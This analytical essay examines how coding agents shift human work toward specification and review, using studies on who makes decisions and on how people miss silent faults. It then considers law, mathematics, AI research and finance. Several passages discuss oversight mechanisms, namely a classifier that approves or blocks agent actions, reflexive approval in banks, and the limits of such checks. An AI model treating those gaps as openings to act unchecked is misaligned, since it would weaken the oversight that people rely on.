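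One developer gave Dhanorkar and colleagues another example. If an agent is told that a journey goes from X to Y with a break at T, it will write a route through T, but the developer wanted a new setting for how long the break lasts.

Developers have trouble noticing when a sentence they wrote has two meanings, because they already know which one they intend. Some have the agent question them about a plan until it has no more questions. Others have two models draft plans separately and compare the plans, but this won't reveal the ambiguity if both models interpret the sentence the same way.

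A programmer who skips the specification and corrects the agent's program afterwards is unlikely to find the difference between A and B, because both programs look the same to the person resetting the password. Skipping the specification is tempting now that code takes so little effort to produce.

Writing everything down takes extra work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and one kept specifying the programming language even when it seemed obvious. An agent can also follow a written plan less closely as a long run goes on. Developers on Reddit deal with this by repeating the plan at each step or by adding hooks, which can automatically run the relevant test after every edit, for example.

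Nobody has measured well how much specifications help. Reddit users say detailed plans let agents finish in one pass or run for days, but Park and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether more planning leads to fewer corrections. One of their participants said that a plan never captures everything its author wants, and that the gaps show up only in review.

### Who makes the decisions

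Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

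Claude took about ten actions after each prompt. It took about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

The 70% may overstate how much people decide. If an agent writing the reset page makes the link last 24 hours without telling anyone, it has decided how the product behaves. The rating model might classify that choice as execution, or leave it off the list if nobody mentioned it.

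The same study rated how well each user understood the task. It counted a session as a "verified success" if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and found at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, a commit, or the user saying so. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Many successful sessions would leave no such sign. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the higher-rated users.

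Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not programming in general. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notices when it gets one wrong. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than the software group, perhaps because they are more likely to tell Claude that it has done what they asked.

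Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, which makes it less likely that experts succeeded more often because they chose easier tasks. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so users may look less expert because their session is going badly, which could explain some of the gap in success.

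Anthropic also couldn't see what happened afterwards, including whether anyone used the code. It left out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in that kind of use, since nobody is in the conversation once the agent starts.

During the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. These changes are consistent with people moving from the code to the work around it, but the figures cover all users, so they don't prove that developers do less debugging.

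### How well people judge the result

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested supervision directly in *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026). They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom had not noticed that they weren't checking properly until something went wrong. Then 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the required checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

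One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the silent fault was that the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't reveal the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a result, or 39%. Of the 43 times they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five on 34. The researchers traced where the checking broke down:

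| How far the participant got | Number of 71 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without taking all these steps. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so the biggest loss came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases, people misread the evidence they had.

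Participants who caught a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. This suggests that feedback helps, although they also had more practice by then.

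A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a failed check, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though that second group had only six people.

These were short tasks with planted faults and nothing at stake, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. Detection ranged from 8% of participants on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how often developers miss faults at work. The high confidence of participants who missed a fault is more worrying.

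Programming knowledge seemed to matter in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, whereas Anthropic found that people in other occupations did almost as well as software engineers. This could be because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic could count a session as a verified success if its tests passed, while Dissanayake and colleagues deliberately used faults that passed the tests. An accountant may therefore be nearly as good as a programmer at getting a working tool from an agent, but much worse at noticing a security flaw that lets strangers log in to it.

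### Promotion, or responsibility without control

Quigley makes the optimistic case, arguing that code was always just something engineers had to produce to get a useful product. Now that it takes less effort, they can concentrate on what should exist and whether it worked. Engineers at Salesforce add that some problems need better requirements or product judgement, and warn that developers may be tempted to write code instead because it is so easy to produce. On the optimistic view, the best developers become more valuable because each of their instructions sets off more work. This fits Anthropic's data, in which experts got about 12 actions and 3,200 words from Claude per prompt, and novices about five actions and 600 words.

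There is also reason to expect planning to be harder to automate than coding. In an April 2026 passage that Willison reproduced, Lalit Maganti recalled spending weeks on designs that an AI had led him into and that later failed. He pointed out that a machine can check whether code compiles and passes tests, but not whether a design is right. If agents improved at coding mainly because computers could score their attempts, they should improve more slowly at design. *TraceML* (2026), by Yan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared people and agents in machine-learning contests and found that the agents explored little and kept repeating narrow loops.

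The pessimistic case starts with an argument from Dissanayake and colleagues that a person who gives final approval isn't meaningfully responsible if she can't evaluate what she approves. One participant had accepted code after understanding what it was expected to output but not everything about how it worked. The underlying problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. An Anthropic employee, quoted by Winsome Marketing, wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

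Pessimists can also point out that agents already do some of the planning. Developers on Reddit have one model write a plan and another criticise it until the two agree, and Claude chose how to divide Quigley's pull requests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described one future in which AI improves itself without people and another, the path it places itself on, in which people keep control of the direction while AI does most of the work.

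Both sides can be right about today's developers. A programmer who knows her product well may have a better job than before, while a colleague who approves changes to an unfamiliar system takes the blame for faults she had little chance of finding. The two sides disagree more clearly about what comes next.

### What the figures would have to show

If the optimists are right, people should keep making about 70% of planning decisions or more, even as their 20% share of execution decisions shrinks. If agents take over planning next, the 70% should start to fall too. Anthropic suggests that if expertise starts to make less difference to success, models are probably supplying the judgement that users now bring.

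Neither prediction can be checked yet, because Anthropic published only one average for the whole seven months. The closest thing to a series over time is the index introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

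That steep rise doesn't show that planning is moving to Claude, because a person who writes the high-level prompt may still have made every important decision about what to do. Only the top level of the scale, where AI finds the problem itself and takes the work to deployment without a person, would clearly include planning. Anthropic says none of its measured work has reached that level. The index also covers only one company, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that AI systems are judging AI work.

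By contrast, Anthropic (2026) found in its March economic report that people's use of Claude had become slightly more collaborative since November 2025, both in its chat product and through its API. But the figures cover all kinds of work, not just software development, and Claude can still do most of the planning in a collaborative conversation.

A monthly series could also mislead, because a change in the mix of work can move the overall figure even if nobody changes how they work. If people always made 40% of the planning decisions when fixing bugs and 80% in all other work, their overall share would be 67% when bug fixing made up 33% of sessions, and 72% when it made up 19%, as it did in April 2026.

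Approved plans are harder to classify. If Claude proposes logging the account out on every device and the programmer agrees, either could be credited with the decision. Crediting the person who approved it could keep the figure at 70% long after agents had started doing most of the thinking. In Anthropic's earlier data, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that approval still involves judgement. A useful series would record who proposed each decision, who accepted it, and how often people rejected proposals.

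## Will law, research and other knowledge work follow the same course?

People in other fields will probably let AI do more of their work, as software developers have, but they won't all stop reading the result. Mathematicians are the most likely to stop, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has read. Most lawyers now use AI, but few law firms use agents, and American courts punish lawyers who file citations they haven't checked. In AI research, agents can already do the engineering, but in a small test published in July 2026, expert judges rejected both of their results.

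### Five conditions

Five features of software work made it easier for agents to take over the writing while people read less, and anyone can look for them in another field:

1. A machine can tell good work from bad for much less than an expert's time would cost.
2. People can undo a mistake easily, including its effects on others.
3. An agent finds what it needs in files and can deliver the result as a file.
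4. A single mistake usually costs little.
5. No law requires a named person to read the result.

An agent can start on work that is held in files, and it can find its own mistakes when the work is easy to check, which is the main reason software came first. Whether a person can safely leave the agent's work unread depends on how easy the work is to undo, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone has a legal duty to review it. A field could therefore use many agents while people still read everything they produced.

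The conditions apply to tasks more than to whole professions. Changing the colour of a button meets all five, but building a password-reset page doesn't, because a mistake there can let a stranger into someone's account. The scores below are rough judgements about typical work in each field.

| Condition | Law (court filings) | Mathematics | Machine-learning research | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
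| Cheap automatic check | Partly met: software can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that it supports the argument | Met for proofs written in Lean | Partly met: a program can score a trained model, but not whether the experiment answers the question | Partly met: a program can reconcile accounts, but a bad loan may take years to show |
| Easy undoing | Not met: a lawyer can withdraw a brief, but may already have lost the case | Mostly met: authors can withdraw a paper, though others may have built on it | Mostly met: researchers can repeat an experiment, but lose the computing time | Partly met: a bank can refund a card payment, but not always recover a transfer |
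| Work held in files | Mostly met: judgments are in databases, but clients explain a lot in person | Met: definitions and proofs are text | Met: code, data and results are on computers | Mostly met: records are digital, but lenders also judge people they meet |
| Low cost of one error | Not met: one invented case can damage a client and a career | Mostly met: a wrong theorem rarely hurts anyone | Partly met: most errors waste computing time, but a bad safety test could hide a danger | Varies: small for a card payment, large for a corporate loan |
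| No legal duty to read | Not met: the lawyer who signs must have read the cited cases | Met: referees read papers by custom | Met: researchers can publish code nobody has read | Varies: executives must certify that they have reviewed a listed American company's accounts, but nobody has to read each card payment |

### Lawyers use AI but few use agents

Ordinary AI use is now common in the professions. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) reports that 74% of 1,816 people surveyed in law, tax, accounting and related work in March and April 2026 used AI tools several times a week. Relativity's *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026) reports that 80.5% of legal professionals use AI.

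Agents are much rarer. For its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), Thomson Reuters Institute asked more than 1,500 professionals about "agentic AI", meaning systems that complete multi-step tasks without guidance at each step. Only 15% said their organisation used it, and another 53% said theirs was planning or considering it. Furman's *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* puts use at 16% of law firms and 18% of companies' legal departments.

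Thomson Reuters and Relativity both sell AI products to lawyers, so they have no reason to understate adoption. The small figure for agents is therefore more believable than the large ones for AI in general. Even so, an organisation that "uses agentic AI" may have only one trial project.

Most legal use of AI still resembles the chat stage of software development. Among legal professionals who use generative AI, 80% use it for research and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. One American attorney who was surveyed said that agents remove "oversight a step too far", and preferred to write a prompt and review the output.

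In the same survey, 77% of professionals expected agents to be central to their work by 2030, but such expectations have been wrong before. A year earlier, 29% had expected generative AI to become central within twelve months, but the share who said it was central rose by only three percentage points in that time.

### What a lawyer's signature means

Under a procedural rule called Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers New York held in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on.

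A trademark case in New York shows the risk of leaving review to AI alone. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a defence lawyer who found cases through an internet search, put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his answer contained another false citation, and he then filed a third document with another invented case.

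In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing attorney who had exposed the citations. She held that even by his own account he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. She didn't object to the use of AI in legal research or writing.

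Lawyers can't pass this duty on to another person either. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a lawyer who let others use his login to file papers he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated the AI drafting as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties.

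Some states are adding explicit rules. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Bar associations also give stricter, nonbinding advice. Pamela Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, tells lawyers to treat anything AI writes as a first-day clerk's draft and to audit every line.

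The duty to read limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose a lawyer spends 15 hours drafting a brief and 20 hours reading the 60 cases it cites, at 20 minutes each. If an agent cuts the drafting to one hour, the whole job falls from 35 hours to 21. The job is then only 1.7 times as fast, although drafting is 15 times as fast. A programmer may be allowed to skip the reading too, but a lawyer who skips it breaks the rules.

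### Lawyers who didn't read

Many lawyers break them anyway. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. UNC Law Library reports that it contained 1,058 American cases by the start of June 2026, about 40% involving attorneys and the rest involving people who represented themselves. American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

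So a legal duty doesn't ensure that people read, although those who are caught can face serious penalties. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers whose side had described invented cases and quotations as typos, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Five days later a judge in Mississippi disqualified all four lawyers in a contract dispute because both sides had filed citations that AI had made up. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports that she also imposed fines and sent her order to state bar associations.

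The problem may have peaked. Keckley (2026) reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Better models, automatic citation checkers and more careful lawyers could each explain the decline, but it could also be that judges no longer bother to write about these mistakes. The database includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and a court discussed, and American courts handle millions of cases a year, so these counts can't show how often lawyers file work they haven't read.

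The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 AI errors in court filings, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). In 53% of them the cited case didn't exist, in 20% the quotation was false, and in 26% the filing misrepresented a real case.

Invented cases and false quotations make up 73% of the known errors, and a search in a legal database would reveal most of them with little effort. Somebody has to understand the judgment to notice that a case has been misrepresented. Because these errors are harder to catch, they probably make up a larger share of the mistakes in unread filings than the 26% they make up of known errors. Their share should also grow as more lawyers use automatic citation checkers. Similarly, in software, a test suite catches a crash more easily than a misunderstood request.

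The lawyer in the trademark case relied on language models to review his brief, although he could have used a research database through a bar library, and a simple search would have exposed all 14 invented cases. Specialist AI research tools aren't a safe substitute, because even those that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library. Newer tools may do better, but the error rate must be very low for a long brief. If one citation in 1,000 is invented, a brief with 60 citations has a 6% chance of containing at least one fake.

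Legal databases can also contain errors. In June 2023, in the first prominent case of this kind, Judge Castel attached an invented judgment to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, at first included the invented judgment's full text, with links. Within days they replaced it with an image without searchable text or links.

In court, opposing lawyers have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, a protection that most software teams lack. This protection worked in the trademark case but failed in March 2026, when opposing counsel missed two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in an appeal. The federal appeals court in Chicago said the oversight gave it pause, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

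### Mathematics that nobody has to read

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. At 20 hours per manuscript, a referee would need about 14,400 hours, or seven years of full-time work, to read them all. Anyone can check the Lean proofs by computer without reading them or relying on OpenAI's word.

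As with proofs about software, a person still has to read the statement being proved. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but a small mistake in one of its definitions can turn a famous problem into an easy one.

Lean also covers only part of the release, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, hadn't gone through the standard procedure. Because OpenAI chose what to publish, the release can't show how often the model failed.

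Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, while a referee also judges whether the theorem is new or interesting. Lean's check also doesn't help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Mathematicians may mind this more than software companies do, because they often read proofs for the ideas, while a company mainly wants a program that works. If hundreds of manuscripts arrive at once, people will probably rely on Lean for most of them and read only the few that matter to their own work.

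### AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do more of a research project than the programming. They used questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

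Two papers are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be especially critical of someone else's answer to their own question. But the result fits METR's findings on evaluation design and on code changes that pass the tests. In both, experts also rejected much of what the models produced.

The AI companies' own measures are more impressive. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

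Anthropic's index estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI instead set a threshold and says it has passed it, so the two results don't show which company is ahead. Each company also chose its own definition and collected its own data. A high figure may impress investors but worry regulators, so it isn't clear whether a company would be tempted to overstate or understate it.

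Neither measure shows that people have stopped choosing what to study, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. A larger version of the test by Kirgis and colleagues would be more convincing, with dozens of unpublished questions and outside experts who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work.

### Finance

Banks and payment companies use agents, but some of the best-known examples are in software development. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week after human review. At DBS, a bank in Singapore, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The American bank BNY says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, though this doesn't show how many of the agents do important work.

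Hsu and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from T0 to T4, and their examples show that human approval varies widely within finance. A loan agent at T2 gathers a customer's records and fills in the application, but a person approves each change to the bank's systems. At T3, an agent closes low-risk alerts about suspicious trades and passes difficult ones to a person. At T4, a system approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, without a person approving each decision.

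Automatic card-fraud checks are much older than coding agents. Banks could run them without human approval because each payment is fairly small, the system works within fixed limits, and no person could decide fast enough. A corporate loan is larger, and there is time for somebody to read the assessment.

Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank that says people approve an agent's actions should fail if its approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". This could stop banks from counting habitual clicking as oversight. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so banks would learn more by occasionally planting a harmless mistake and seeing whether anyone objects.

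In April 2026, American banking regulators issued guidance on the risks of models, but it doesn't cover generative AI or agents. Hsu and colleagues argue that the lack of a common standard slows adoption, because banks and regulators can't easily judge which agents to trust. Mike Hsu used to run the agency that supervises America's national banks, but he and his colleagues are also promoting their own standard.

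### Automatic approval spreads beyond coding

AI companies are bringing practices from software development to people in other fields. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks an agent's actions, would become the default the following week. The change covers new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic said it would notify the administrators of larger organisations before changing their default.

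In data Anthropic published in August, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts did, but Anthropic acknowledges that the data apply only to Claude Code. Mistakes in other work can be harder to undo than a bad edit to a file, which a programmer can fix by restoring yesterday's version. A lawyer, for example, can't take back an email that the other side has read. There is also no obvious reason the classifier would stop an agent from adding an invented case to a brief, because the agent is only editing a document.

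People are also using coding agents more for work other than coding. Writing and data analysis had doubled to about 20% of Claude Code sessions by April 2026. According to Anthropic, the fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and legal occupations.

Those groups may have started very small. Anthropic also had a model infer users' jobs instead of asking them, and the model could do this in about 70% of sessions. And a lawyer who uses Claude Code may still be making software, such as a program that searches a folder of contracts for missing clauses. She could do this quite well without learning to code, since knowledge of the subject mattered more in these sessions than a background in programming.

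### Is software an exception?

Software has a large lead in agent activity, which Anthropic regards as an early stage of adoption. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also sees a "deployment overhang", in which models can work more independently than people let them. If Anthropic is right, other fields are behind software and could catch up, but the lead could also mean that software is an exception.

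Some of the obstacles look temporary, because companies can buy tools and train people. When professionals explained why their organisations' AI plans had stalled, 47% said the tools weren't in place yet and 43% said people lacked training, according to LawSites.

Lawyers and researchers can't easily buy a machine that recognises a sound legal argument or a good research question. A model could assess either, but someone would then have to decide whether to trust the assessment. Agents will probably spread to most office work over the next few years. How much of their work people still read will probably depend on how well a machine can check it and who is liable for mistakes.

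### Four predictions

1. **By 30 June 2028, at least 35% of law firms in the Thomson Reuters Institute's annual survey will use agentic AI.** The figure is now 16%. Across all the professions in the survey, use of generative AI grew from 22% to 40% of organisations in a year, and the same rate of growth would take law firms to 53% in two years. The chance of reaching 35% is perhaps 75%.

2. **No American federal appeals court will accept an automatic check as a substitute for a lawyer reading the cases she cites before the end of 2028.** One published decision accepting such a check would refute this. It is the safest of the four predictions, at about 90%, because judges have been getting stricter and any change would shift work onto the courts.

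3. **By the end of 2028, at least one mathematics journal founded before 2020 will announce that a Lean proof can replace a referee's check of correctness.** The journal could still ask people to judge whether the result is important. The chance is about 65%, since journals change slowly but may soon receive more manuscripts than referees can read.

4. **If researchers repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues on at least ten unpublished questions before the end of 2027, the original authors will reject at least half of the agents' results.** Models are improving quickly, so this deserves only about 60%. If the authors accepted most of the results, it would be good evidence that research judgement can improve quickly even without a cheap automatic check.
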